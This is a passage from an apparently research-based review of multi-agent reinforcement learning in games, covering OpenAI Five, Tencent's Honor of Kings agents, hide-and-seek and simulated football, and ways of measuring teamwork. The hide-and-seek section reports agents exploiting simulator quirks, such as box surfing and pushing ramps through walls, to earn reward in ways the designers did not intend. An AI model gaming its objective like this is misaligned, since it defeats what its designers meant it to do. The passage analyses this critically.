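| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Two games fixed in advance, one drafted |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | One fixed in advance, one drafted, two with the same heroes on both sides |
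| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Drafted |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Drafted |

The defeats all lasted between 36 and 52 minutes, while none of the seven wins up to that point had taken more than 32. According to Berner and colleagues, the early agents looked for big fights instead of gathering resources for later. They won quickly if they got ahead, but if their opponents avoided fighting early, the agents fell behind and could not recover. Later versions avoided fights and gathered gold when they were behind, and in October OpenAI Five won two games against Team Lithium that lasted more than 48 minutes.

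The two defeats in late August took place at The International, the game's world championship. WIN.gg, an esports news site, praised the agents' teamwork in the first game but judged that paiN Gaming clearly dominated by the end. A third party had chosen the heroes to make the sides even. Four days before that game, OpenAI had switched its training from several couriers to one, as in normal play, and removed some inputs that it labelled "cheating" observations in its own records. In the last few days it also made hurried changes to the learning rate, which Berner and colleagues later listed among their "bloopers".

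After August, OpenAI Five won all twelve of its remaining games on the list, but we can't attribute the improvement to any one cause. On 26 August OpenAI enlarged the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million, keeping what it had already learned, and then trained it for months more.

OG had won The International in 2018. According to OpenAI (2019), OpenAI Five's win over OG was the first time an AI had beaten esports professionals on a livestream, as both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had beaten good professionals in private but lost their live professional matches. The first game against OG took 38 minutes and the second took 21.

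The victory came in a restricted version of Dota 2 with only 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI had also removed four items and bonuses that let a player control several units at once. The smaller pool probably favoured the agents, since they had trained only on these heroes and a professional team could not use its knowledge of the other 100.

It also made it possible to calculate the best choice of heroes. There are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five from 17 heroes. OpenAI computed the network's estimate of the chance of winning for each, and at each turn the drafting program picked the hero that gave it the best chance against the strongest possible replies. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that in the first game OG chose heroes with the agents' supposed weaknesses in mind, namely early ambushes and randomness. By the drafting program's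 estimate, OG's first pick was a mistake that raised OpenAI Five's chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1% before play began.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five beat the commentators twice with heroes it had chosen and lost to them when the audience did the drafting, which suggests that the draft mattered a good deal. Later that year and in January 2019, it played five games against Team Lithium and SG Esports without a draft, either with line-ups fixed in advance or with the same heroes on both sides. It won all five, so at least by then it could beat professionals without an advantage in the draft.

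### The Arena

Two games against one team show little about how an agent copes with unusual opponents. OpenAI therefore let the public play against OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April 2019, to test whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat it consistently. Irpan (2019), in a blog post about the OG match, fully expected someone to find a "cheese" strategy, a simple trick that the agents would struggle to handle.

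In an event called the Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five. It won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams.

The percentage includes 3,140 wins in games that the human players abandoned. Many gave up when they were losing, and some left as soon as they saw an unfavourable choice of heroes. A few probably had technical problems or other things to do. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0%. The difference is small, but over 40% of the recorded wins are weak evidence of how the agents would have handled a complete game.

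Ten of the 42 defeats were against the same team, according to Kollortz's *Open AI Five* (2019), a set of seminar slides from Heidelberg University. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that two teams had winning streaks of between three and ten games. If one team won ten times and another at least three, the other 27 teams that beat OpenAI Five shared at most 29 wins, so at least 25 of them won only once.

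Luck could explain a single win but is much less likely to explain a streak. If a team had a 1% chance of winning each game, it would win three in a row once in a million attempts. The teams with streaks were either far stronger than most participants or had found something that worked repeatedly. WIN.gg's report supports the second explanation. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so everyone faced the same version of the agents, and teams repeated whatever had worked best.

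Berner and colleagues do not describe the tactics behind the defeats. People may have tried to exploit weaknesses seen in earlier games. In the August 2018 match against the commentators, human players could easily escape by turning invisible, and the agents often put their wards in useless places, according to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*. However, OpenAI was already working on these weaknesses, and the Arena version had eight more months of development.

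People in the Arena, like the professional games testers in DeepMind's experiment, could study an opponent that did not adapt to them. OpenAI Five was much harder to exploit than the Capture the Flag agents, since only a handful of more than 3,000 teams beat it more than once. But the event lasted only a few days, and a professional team with months to prepare might have found more weaknesses.

### Honor of Kings

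Honor of Kings is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game with the same basic rules as Dota 2. Tencent presented agents that could play 40 of its heroes in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). There were no other restrictions once a match had begun, so players could use any items. The word "Full" in the title is still an exaggeration, because the game had 101 heroes in October 2020.

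Adding heroes makes training harder because the number of possible line-ups grows quickly. With 40 heroes there are about 214 billion ways to form two teams of five, over 40,000 times as many as with 17. Li and colleagues note that with 113 heroes there are 1.56 × 10¹⁶. An agent that trains on random line-ups almost never plays the same combination twice, and what works for one team may not work for another.

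Tencent's solution was to begin with a few fixed teams and mix the heroes only later. The training had three phases:

1. Tencent divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten, and each group into two teams that were about equally strong according to records of human matches. In each group, a separate network learned by playing one fixed team against the other.
2. A larger network learned from these four "teachers". It played the same fixed match-ups itself, while the training program adjusted it to choose actions as the teacher would have done in each situation.
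3. The combined network continued training by self-play, now with random line-ups from all 40 heroes.

The second phase is called distillation. It minimises the sum, over all teachers, of

E[ H(π_teacher, π_student) + (V_teacher − V_student)² ].

Here π is the probability that a network gives to each action, and H, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. V is the estimates of future reward, which the student also learns to copy. Tencent used five such estimates, for different kinds of reward, and added up their errors. E averages over situations that the student reaches in its own play, so the student also learns what the teacher would do after the student's mistakes.

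Training the 40-hero agents took 336 hours with all three phases. Without the first two, the agents were still 400 Elo points short of the target after 480 hours. The fixed teams thus gave the agents a useful start, even though they covered only four match-ups out of billions.

Like OpenAI Five, Tencent's system used a single network for all heroes. During training, its value function also received information about the opponents that was hidden from the policy, as in AlphaStar. OpenAI did not do this, but Berner and colleagues suggest it as a promising direction for Dota 2.

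Tencent had too many possible line-ups to calculate the best draft as OpenAI had. It trained a network to predict the winner from the ten heroes alone, using 30 million samples from the agents' own games. It then searched only the more promising sequences of choices. Teams chosen this way won 68% of test games against teams of the heroes with the highest individual win rates. Since the same agents played for both sides, the advantage must come from the combination of heroes, either because they worked well together or because they countered the other team's heroes. This is better evidence than any win over people that a team differs from the sum of its members, although it concerns how the team was selected, not how its members behaved.

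### The results against people in Honor of Kings

Tencent tested the 40-hero agents against professional teams every week from February to April 2020. The professionals could use their best heroes from the pool and try different strategies. The agents won 40 of 42 matches (95.2%, confidence interval 83.8% to 99.4%). An earlier version with 20 heroes had won all 30 of its matches against professionals.

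In the first five days of May 2020, Tencent let members of the public at about the game's highest rank play against the agents. It offered a title and in-game rewards to anyone who won. The agents won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%.

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents these tests as more rigorous than earlier ones, and they are in terms of the number of matches. It compares the 42 professional matches with eight that it says OpenAI Five played and won, but Berner and colleagues list 13 wins and four losses against professional teams.

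With so many public matches, chance has a negligible effect on the win rates, but the win rates don't show how easy the agents were to exploit. People could play as often as they liked, so a few players who had found a trick could account for many of the 14,767 defeats of Tencent's agents. Tencent did not report how the defeats were distributed or what caused them. Its 97.7% win rate is also not directly comparable with OpenAI's 99.4%, because anybody could enter OpenAI's Arena. Rank measures individual players, so five highly ranked people may not be a practised team.

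The agents' wins could have come from better teamwork or better individual play. They performed about as many actions per minute as top human players, so they did not win simply by acting more often. Their strategy also differed from that of human teams, which commonly open by sending certain types of hero to each of the three lanes. The agents seldom did this. A professional coach called their allocation of resources "a bit weird but effective". When the coach's own team tried parts of this style, it gained slightly more gold and experience in some phases of the game.

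This last observation is useful because the human players had copied the agents' strategy but not their reflexes or precision. If the strategy helped them too, some of its value came from how the team divided its resources. But the evidence is one coach's impression of a slight improvement, with no controlled comparison or figures.

### A proposed match in League of Legends

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a language model from his company xAI, play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. Grok 5 would see the game only through a camera and have human-level reaction times and clicking speeds (VnExpress, *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*). T1, the reigning world champions, accepted (Sheep Esports, 2025). Grok 5 was still unreleased on 7 December 2026, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

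## Strategies observed to arise during training: hide-and-seek and simulated football

A match against people shows only how well a finished team plays. How a team learns to play is easier to follow in a small game that researchers design themselves, because they set the rules and can record every movement. OpenAI did this with hide-and-seek, and DeepMind did it with two-a-side football. In both games, the agents played only against other agents.

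Both studies depend on an autocurriculum, a sequence of ever harder tasks that competing learners create for each other. When the hiders find a better way to hide, the seekers face a harder problem under the same rules. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that the autocurriculum led their hide-and-seek agents through as many as six distinct strategies. Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

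### The rules of hide-and-seek

One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers in a simulated square arena. The arena contains randomly placed walls and rooms, two ramps, and three to nine boxes, at least three of them elongated. Agents can move, drag an object close in front of them, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 are the preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward. At every later step, each hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite. The whole team shares the reward, so a well-hidden agent loses a point whenever a teammate is visible. The only other reward is a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the arena, so agents earn nothing for touching a box or a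 ramp.

Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998, so at the first step, a reward due at the last step still counts for 62% of its full value. The hiders therefore have an incentive to spend the preparation phase on actions that bring reward only later.

Each hide-and-seek agent sees the objects and other agents within a 135-degree cone in front of it, unless something blocks its view, and has 30 range sensors that measure distances all around it. All the agents use copies of one network, as in OpenAI Five. But OpenAI notes that each agent acts independently, on its own observations and memory, so the agents lack OpenAI Five's channel for sharing what they see. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent a separate network, all six strategies still appeared, but only after more games.

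During training, the value function had access to the full state of the game. With the same amount of computation, agents whose value function received only their own view never got past the third strategy.

### The six strategies

1. Running and chasing. At first the hiders run away and the seekers pursue them. A hider in the open is easy to see, so anything that blocks the view is valuable.
2. Fort building, after about 25 million games. The hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside. Chasing no longer works, and the seekers need a way in.
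3. Ramp use, after about 100 million games. The seekers drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump inside. A fort is now safe only if the seekers cannot bring a ramp to it.
4. Ramp defence, after about 110 million games. The hiders use the preparation phase to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there, far from the fort.
5. Box surfing, after about 380 million games. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, gets onto the box and rides it to the fort. Every unlocked box is now a danger to the hiders.
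6. Surf defence, after 458 million games according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The hiders lock all the boxes and ramps in place before they build their fort.

These numbers are approximate. Elsewhere, Baker and colleagues report that their standard agent needed 132 million games to reach ramp defence.

The seekers took 75 million games to learn to get past the hiders' forts with ramps, while the hiders took only 10 million to counter the ramps. This is probably because a seeker gains nothing from a ramp until it drags the ramp to the right place, climbs it and jumps, whereas the hiders already knew how to move and lock objects. Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage and were surprised when the strategies kept changing.

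Learning a new strategy did not always increase a team's reward. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

### Competition, walls and randomness

To compare competition with another source of new behaviour, Baker and colleagues trained agents in the same kind of arena without any hiding or seeking. These agents received a reward of

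0.1 / √N(S)

for reaching a state S, where N(S) is the number of times they had already been there. Novelty therefore paid and repetition did not. When S consisted only of the positions of the boxes, a single agent moved the boxes a great deal, though to no apparent purpose. When S included everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. With such a detailed description almost any movement leads to a new state, so the agents can find novelty without boxes. To get interesting behaviour from this method, the designers had to decide in advance what was interesting. In hide-and-seek, the opponents made boxes worth moving.

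Competition was not enough by itself, however. Baker and colleagues also made the environment less random, and fewer strategies appeared:

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
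| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

In two of the versions without walls, the hiders ran away and held boxes behind them as shields instead of building forts.

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomness helps new strategies to appear. But the big change in the table occurs when the walls are removed, which takes away building material as well as variety, since hiders can turn a room with one door into a fort with a single box. They also tried a simpler arena with one room whose walls never moved, although its doors did. The agents there still went through running, fort building, ramp use and a form of ramp defence, in which the hiders pulled the ramp into the room before blocking the doors. So part of the apparent effect of randomness may come from having walls.

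The table also shows that all six strategies appeared when each team had only one player. The sequence is therefore evidence of competition between the teams, but it does not by itself show that teammates cooperated.

### How far the hiders divided the work

Baker and colleagues report that hiders often brought separate boxes to their building site. To prevent surfing, hiders also locked boxes during the preparation phase. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The researchers take this as a sign that larger teams divide the labour and achieve something a smaller team could not.

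More hiders would lock more boxes even if they did not divide the work. Suppose a lone hider locks 72% of the boxes (an invented figure), and each member of a larger team locks any given box with the same probability, regardless of what the others do. Two hiders would then lock 1 − 0.28² = 92% of the boxes, which is 28% more than one hider. Three would lock 1 − 0.28³ = 98%, or 36% more than one. These increases are close to those Baker and colleagues measured, so hiders who ignored each other could have produced them.

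A few individual games provide better evidence. In the arena with one room, one hider brought the ramp inside while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate. A variant in which three hiders had to protect food from two seekers provides an even clearer case. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, although Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance. As soon as they had finished, the third fetched a box and closed the trap, without blocking the other two's way out.

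The third hider's behaviour was useful only because the other two were pushing, so this is coordination. However, the evidence is a description of selected games. Baker and colleagues did not test whether the trap still worked when one of the hiders was replaced with an agent from another training run.

### Box surfing and other exploits

In hide-and-seek, an agent standing on a box could grab the box and move, taking it along. This worked because the simulator applied force directly to the agent's body, whether or not it was touching the ground, and grabbing an object tied the agent to it. A person standing on a box cannot drag it this way, because pulling the box forward pushes the person back.

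This behaviour resulted from how OpenAI let its agents move. The simulator correctly calculated the motion from a force that a real body could not produce. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, less accurately calls it a bug in the physics simulator.

According to Dharna and colleagues, early versions of the game had no boundaries, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. OpenAI added outer walls and the penalty for leaving the arena. Hiders also discovered that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at exactly the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach, because of a fault in how the simulator handles contact between objects.

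Forts and box surfing both arose because training reinforces whatever earns more reward, whether or not the designers intended it. People see a fort as clever and a ramp pushed through a wall as cheating because they know what the arena is supposed to represent. A learned strategy depends on the environment as programmed, so one that relies on a quirk will fail wherever the quirk is missing. If OpenAI's agents had moved by pushing against the floor, the fifth and sixth strategies would probably never have appeared.

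### Football with simple bodies

DeepMind's football players had a harder task than locking boxes, because a pass works only if one player kicks the ball to a place that a teammate reaches. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, in which each player was a sphere with two fixed arms. It could accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicked the ball by spinning. Matches between two teams of two ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Each player chose an action twenty times a second and observed the position and speed of the ball and all the other players.

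The training resembled that of the Capture the Flag agents. Liu and colleagues trained a population of 32 agents and drew four at random for every match, so teammates varied as much as opponents did. Each agent maximised

E[ Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ(t) ],

where j runs over four rewards: for scoring, for conceding (a penalty), for moving towards the ball, and for moving the ball towards the opposing goal. Each reward had its own weight α and its own discount factor γ, and both changed by copying and mutation according to who won. An agent could therefore value a goal in the distant future while looking only a moment ahead when running to the ball.

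The players first moved at random, then all chased the ball, and later spread out. The share of time that teammates spent at least five metres apart fell at first and then rose. Liu and colleagues counted a pass whenever two teammates kicked the ball in succession. The total number of passes hardly changed during training, but passes of more than ten metres became much more common. Harder kicking alone does not explain this, because it should also have led to more long interceptions, but their number stayed the same.

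Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether an agent took account of its teammate. At each moment they replaced the teammate's position in the agent's observations with ten alternatives, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the agent's choice of action changed. As training went on, the teammate's position had a growing effect, larger than that of either opponent's position. This rules out both players merely reacting to the ball. But an agent that only kept out of its teammate's way would also pass the test.

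A staged situation, or probe task, comes closer to testing cooperation. One player has the ball, both opponents stand in front of it, and a teammate waits on one side or the other. Liu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each side at two points in one agent's training. Across both sides, they counted 31 successful passes and 190 interceptions at the earlier point, and 132 passes and 51 interceptions at the later one. Earlier in training, the player had tried to dribble through by itself wherever its teammate was.

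### Football with humanoid bodies

DeepMind then gave the players simulated human bodies, in a study that *Science Robotics* published in 2022. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. Each body has 56 controllable joint movements, all of which the player sets about 33 times a second. A player that acts at random falls over, so it has almost no chance of discovering football by trial and error. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the players in three stages.

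The first stage taught movement. Liu and colleagues recorded an hour and 45 minutes of people acting out football scenes and cut the recordings into clips of four to eight seconds. They trained a separate policy to imitate each clip, then combined the policies into one controller. The controller takes a "motor intention", a list of 60 numbers that describes what the body should do next, and converts it into joint movements. From then on, the players learned to choose intentions instead of joint movements. DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* explains that even random intentions produce coherent movements, which makes trial and error far more productive.

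The second stage consisted of four drills for a single player: following a moving target, following one while dribbling the ball, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant target. For each drill, Liu and colleagues trained a population of policies and selected the best. They then trained a second policy to imitate it without observing the target, so that the copy learned a general behaviour, such as dribbling in no particular direction.

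In the third stage, populations of 16 agents played two-a-side matches. The agents learned from rewards like those in the earlier football study, minus a penalty for departing from the drills:

J(π) − λ E[ Σₜ D(π, β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄) ].

J is the usual return, μ₁ to μ₄ are the four drill policies, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the β weights add up to 1. The penalty compares the player's policy with a mixture of the drill policies, so it stays fairly small as long as the player resembles any one of them. A player can therefore run as in the first drill and switch to the third when it has a chance to shoot.

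Both members of a team were copies of the same agent, as with OpenAI Five. This makes cooperation easier than in the earlier football study, where teammates were drawn at random from the population.

In the first day of training, the players learned to run, to get up after a fall and to chase the ball, often both at once. Teamwork developed over the following weeks:

| Measure | During the first day | At the end |
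|---|---|---|
| Influence of the ball's position, compared with the teammate's | 40 times as great | Less than 5 times |
| Influence of the ball's position, compared with either opponent's | 700 times as great | About 10 times |
| Passer kicks towards the receiver's side in a probe task | Less than 50% | 60% |
| Correlation between expected goals and the ball going to the receiver's side | Negative | 0.2 to 0.4 |

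Liu and colleagues also measured division of labour as the proportion of time in which exactly one of a team's two players was within two metres of the ball. This proportion fell at first and later rose above 0.85. By the end of training, 6% of touches were passes of at least five metres, and about 40% of these passes went further than ten metres.

Positioning also improved. Liu and colleagues measured this with off-ball scoring opportunity, a statistic from the analysis of professional football. It is high when a player without the ball controls a part of the pitch that a pass can reach and from which a goal is likely. The average for players receiving long passes rose considerably during training, although no reward depended on it.

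The humanoids had evidently learned to stay out of each other's way, but the evidence that they passed deliberately is weaker. In the probe task, a passer that always kicked forwards but chose its side at random would score 50%, so 60% is only a modest preference for the teammate's side. The simple players' results in their own probe task were much more convincing, although the two tasks differ.

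### What the designers supplied

Researchers call a behaviour "emergent" if nobody programmed it or rewarded it directly, as with forts, box surfing and long passes. But the designers still strongly influenced which behaviours could emerge.

In hide-and-seek, the researchers provided boxes that agents could drag, ramps for getting over walls, and a head start long enough for building. Seemingly small changes could affect how long learning took and which strategies arose. Learning could take far longer if there were fewer elongated boxes, or if each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team. In another variant, the hiders earned extra reward for food that appeared at changing places in the middle of the arena. They built a fort large enough to enclose the food area when it was a fifth as wide as the arena, but when it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built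 a small fort for themselves.

In the football studies, the designers rewarded players for running towards the ball, which helps to explain why they all chased it at first. In the 2019 study, copying and mutation then reduced the weight of this reward, and the players spread out partly because of that reduction. The weight fell because agents with less of this incentive won more often, so competition also contributed to the change.

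The humanoids received much more help. One of their drills was kicking a ball to a target, and a pass is the same kick with a teammate as the target. They still had to learn when to pass and where to stand. Liu and colleagues tested how much the help mattered by training more populations without parts of it. Without the drills, the players in two of three runs moved around the pitch by rolling on the floor. In the third they learned to run, but they moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. When Liu and colleagues kept the drills but rewarded the players only for scoring, they scored some goals but could not get up after a fall.

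The researchers also tried to encourage teamwork directly by adding rewards for kicking the ball to a teammate and for spreading out. These players performed worse overall. The ball moved towards the opposing goal about 30% more slowly, while most other measures of play stayed about the same. The designers therefore could not easily have improved the standard version's teamwork by rewarding it directly.

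Designers can also replace part of the autocurriculum with a curriculum they design themselves. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) returned to the two-a-side game with simple bodies and, aiming to reduce the experience needed, divided training into three steps: one player alone, one against one, and two against two. In the later steps, the players competed against experts from the previous step. This too produced coordinated team play.

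*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents the most to start with. It revisited hide-and-seek using an AI model that already had general knowledge of objects and tools from training on web data. The model saw the arena through computer-generated images, acted by writing short Python programs, and wrote down lessons for the next round after every five games. Hiders built a shelter by the fourth round and seekers used a ramp by the tenth, within about 50 games.

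Chi and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison of learning efficiency with OpenAI's 25 and 100 million games, although they make much the same comparison in their abstract. Their model did not have to learn from scratch what a ramp is for, and its training data may have included reports of the 2019 strategies, which were widely covered. The experiment also had only one hider and one seeker, and the seeker started after the hider had finished, so it tested neither teamwork nor simultaneous play.

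### What a few training runs can establish

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents built forts without any reward for building, and a single run is enough to prove that this is possible.

Too few training runs have been reported to show how reliably these strategies appear. Baker and colleagues plotted three runs of hide-and-seek, and Liu and colleagues ran their standard humanoid training three times, with similarly good results each time. A method that worked in only 37% of runs would still succeed three times out of three 5% of the time. Three runs are also too few to show that the strategies must come in a particular order, or that ramp use typically takes 75 million games longer than fort building.

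Measurements of play also depend on the opponents. In the 2019 football study, Liu and colleagues selected three teams as a fixed standard for judging the others. Team A won or drew 60% of its games against B, B won or drew 71% against C, and C won or drew 65% against A. Elo ratings ranked B highest, which wrongly implied that it should beat A. A team's passing may likewise look better or worse depending on which of the three it faces.

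Watching the agents also cannot show why a behaviour appeared. Box movement in the preparation phase increased when the hiders began to build forts, but Baker and colleagues point out that this measure is ambiguous, partly because it does not show which way the boxes went. The firmest conclusions in these studies come from experiments that changed one thing, such as removing the drills or moving the teammate.

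Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether work like this aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to produce agents that can solve problems they have never encountered. OpenAI tested whether the hide-and-seek skills carried over to other tasks and got mixed results.

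## Measurements that separate teamwork from individual skill

A win rate does not show how much of a team's success comes from teamwork and how much from its members' speed, accuracy or information. Researchers have tried to separate teamwork from individual skill by handicapping agents, examining their networks, training them without sight of the game, and directly measuring how much teammates help or hinder each other.

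### Reaction time and aim in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues could not measure reaction times directly during a match, so they instead timed how long players took to tag an opponent who had just come into view at close range.

| Measure | FTW agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the player attempts a tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time until a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
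| Tag attempts that hit | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made from more than 5 map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

The second average covers only encounters that ended in a tag, so the agents' figure can be lower than their first. But people had the advantage of a sharper picture and finer controls, which may explain why they could hit distant opponents and the agents could not.

To test how much the agents relied on their aim, Jaderberg and colleagues randomly cancelled some of the agents' tags in matches against medium-strength scripted bots. As the agents' accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, their win rate fell from 100% to 90%. With human-level accuracy they still won more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was about the same as people's. Accurate aim therefore accounted for a good deal of their superiority. However, the agents had no chance to retrain, so they may have kept picking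 fights they could no longer win.

A similar experiment made the agents slower to tag. Their win rate did not change when they took up to 375 ms on average, but it fell to 85% at 448 ms. People needed 627 ms, so the experiment does not show how the agents would have done with human reactions.

Even a perfect handicap on aim and reactions would not affect the agents' other individual skills, such as navigating a maze and remembering where the bases are. Any remaining advantage could come from these skills or from teamwork.

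### Reactions and information in Dota 2

OpenAI Five received an observation every four frames, and the game ran for another four frames while the network computed its action. Its reaction time was therefore five to eight frames, depending on when an event happened. This is 167 to 267 ms, or 217 ms on average, and it didn't change with how much was going on in the game. Berner and colleagues compare this with a typical human reaction time of 250 ms in controlled tests, and note that people are probably slower during a real game.

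Its access to information was probably a greater advantage. For each of up to 189 units, the network received exact figures such as position, speed, attack damage and health over the last 16 time steps. Human players have to click to see much of this. Berner and colleagues don't believe the difference significantly biases the comparison with people. But they report no matches in which the agents were slower or saw less at a time, so there is no equivalent of the Capture the Flag handicaps.

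Better information can also look like teamwork. Five copies of a network that all receive an opponent's exact health at the same moment can converge on a weakened opponent without communicating, whereas five people need someone to notice the weakness and tell the others. This makes it hard to attribute OpenAI Five's well-timed group attacks to either teamwork or individual skill.

### Probing the Capture the Flag agent

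A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact about the game from a network's internal activity. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded the agent's hidden state **h**, the list of numbers that its recurrent networks carry from one step to the next, in 4.5 million game situations. For each fact they fitted a logistic regression,

P(yes | **h**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + b)),

which means finding the weights **w** and the constant b that best reproduce the known answers. The agent itself doesn't change.

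Jaderberg and colleagues used 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate. They asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which makes 200 features. They tested each probe on games it had not been fitted to. Its score is the probability that it rates a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so guessing scores 50%. The probe for whether both flags were on the ground away from their bases scored 91% for the full agent and 70% for an agent trained by self-play.

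During training, facts about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by facts about the opposing base and picking up the flag, and later by facts about tagging and the teammate's situation. One would expect this order if the agents learned to fetch flags before they learned to work together.

One neuron was active almost exactly when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. A neuron counted as selective for a fact if, in more than 97% of time steps over 100 games, a single threshold on its activation correctly indicated whether the fact was true. The full agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. But the game displays the status of the flags on the screen, so the agent may have read its teammate's flag status from the display instead of keeping track of the teammate.

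Jaderberg and colleagues also analysed behaviour without deciding in advance what to look for. They cut games into two-second clips, described each clip by 56 yes-or-no features such as which players were visible, and had a program sort similar clips into 32 groups. Some groups matched familiar tactics, such as waiting in the opposing base for the flag to reappear, which emerged early in training and only in agents with the slow network. The rise and fall of teammate-following also comes from this analysis. The agents' mix of behaviours was closest to people's after 200,000 of the 450,000 training games, so further training made the agents play less like people.

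### OpenAI Five's predictions of team attacks

OpenAI trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict from each hero's hidden state whether that hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, define the number that the decoder should output at step t as

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ), with γ = 1 − 1/900,

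where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The target is therefore 1 just before the event, and lower the further away it is: about 0.78 half a minute before, 0.61 a minute before and 0.47 a minute and a half before. OpenAI Five trained on pieces of games only 34 seconds long, so the attack often lay beyond the end of the piece. In that case the decoder's own prediction at the end of the piece served as yₜ₊₁.

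Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games and found that the decoders could anticipate the team's attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Berner and colleagues report that during the first game against OG, the decoders several times predicted that all five heroes would join an attack, and all five did. In a few cases the decoders left out one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere on the map. When two heroes attacked a tower, the predictions for both rose, then fell back to zero as human players chased the heroes away.

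OpenAI did not let the training of these decoders change the main network, so the network was not trained to predict attacks. Its hidden state still contained information about coming attacks, which Raiman and colleagues take as evidence of planning.

But a decoder may make the forecast itself. Someone watching five heroes march towards a tower can predict an attack without knowing their plans, and the hidden state contains much of what a spectator can see. A useful control would be a decoder that receives only the current observations. If it predicted attacks equally well, the hidden state would add no evidence of a plan. The agreement between the five heroes' predictions is also weak evidence of a joint plan, because five copies of one network received nearly the same observations.

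Even if the hidden state contains a plan, the part of the network that chooses actions may not use it. Researchers could test this by altering the hidden state so that the decoder predicts an attack on a different building, then checking whether the hero goes there. Neither Raiman and colleagues nor Berner and colleagues report such an experiment, and the Capture the Flag probes have the same limitation. DeepMind's first football study provides better evidence on this point, because moving the teammate in an agent's observations changed what the agent did.

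### Teams that play blind

If a task always begins and unfolds in the same way, a team can succeed by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether teams could succeed this way in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a widely used benchmark for cooperative learning. SMAC consists of 14 small battles against StarCraft II's built-in opponent. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings. Winning takes tactics such as concentrating fire on one enemy after another. By 2022, the best methods won most of the battles nearly every time.

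Ellis and colleagues trained "blind" teams whose policies received only the agent's identity and the current time step. They used two standard methods, MAPPO and QMIX. MAPPO trains the policies using a value function that is given the full state, and QMIX combines the agents' individual value estimates into one for the team. The blind teams had the same central information during training as normal teams, but never observed allies or enemies while playing.

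The blind teams were worse overall, but in some battles those trained with MAPPO did as well as teams that could see. In others, such as one with 27 units against 30, they won often but clearly less often than teams that could see. At least one blind team learned to play well in all but four battles. In one of those four, six units have to block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers.

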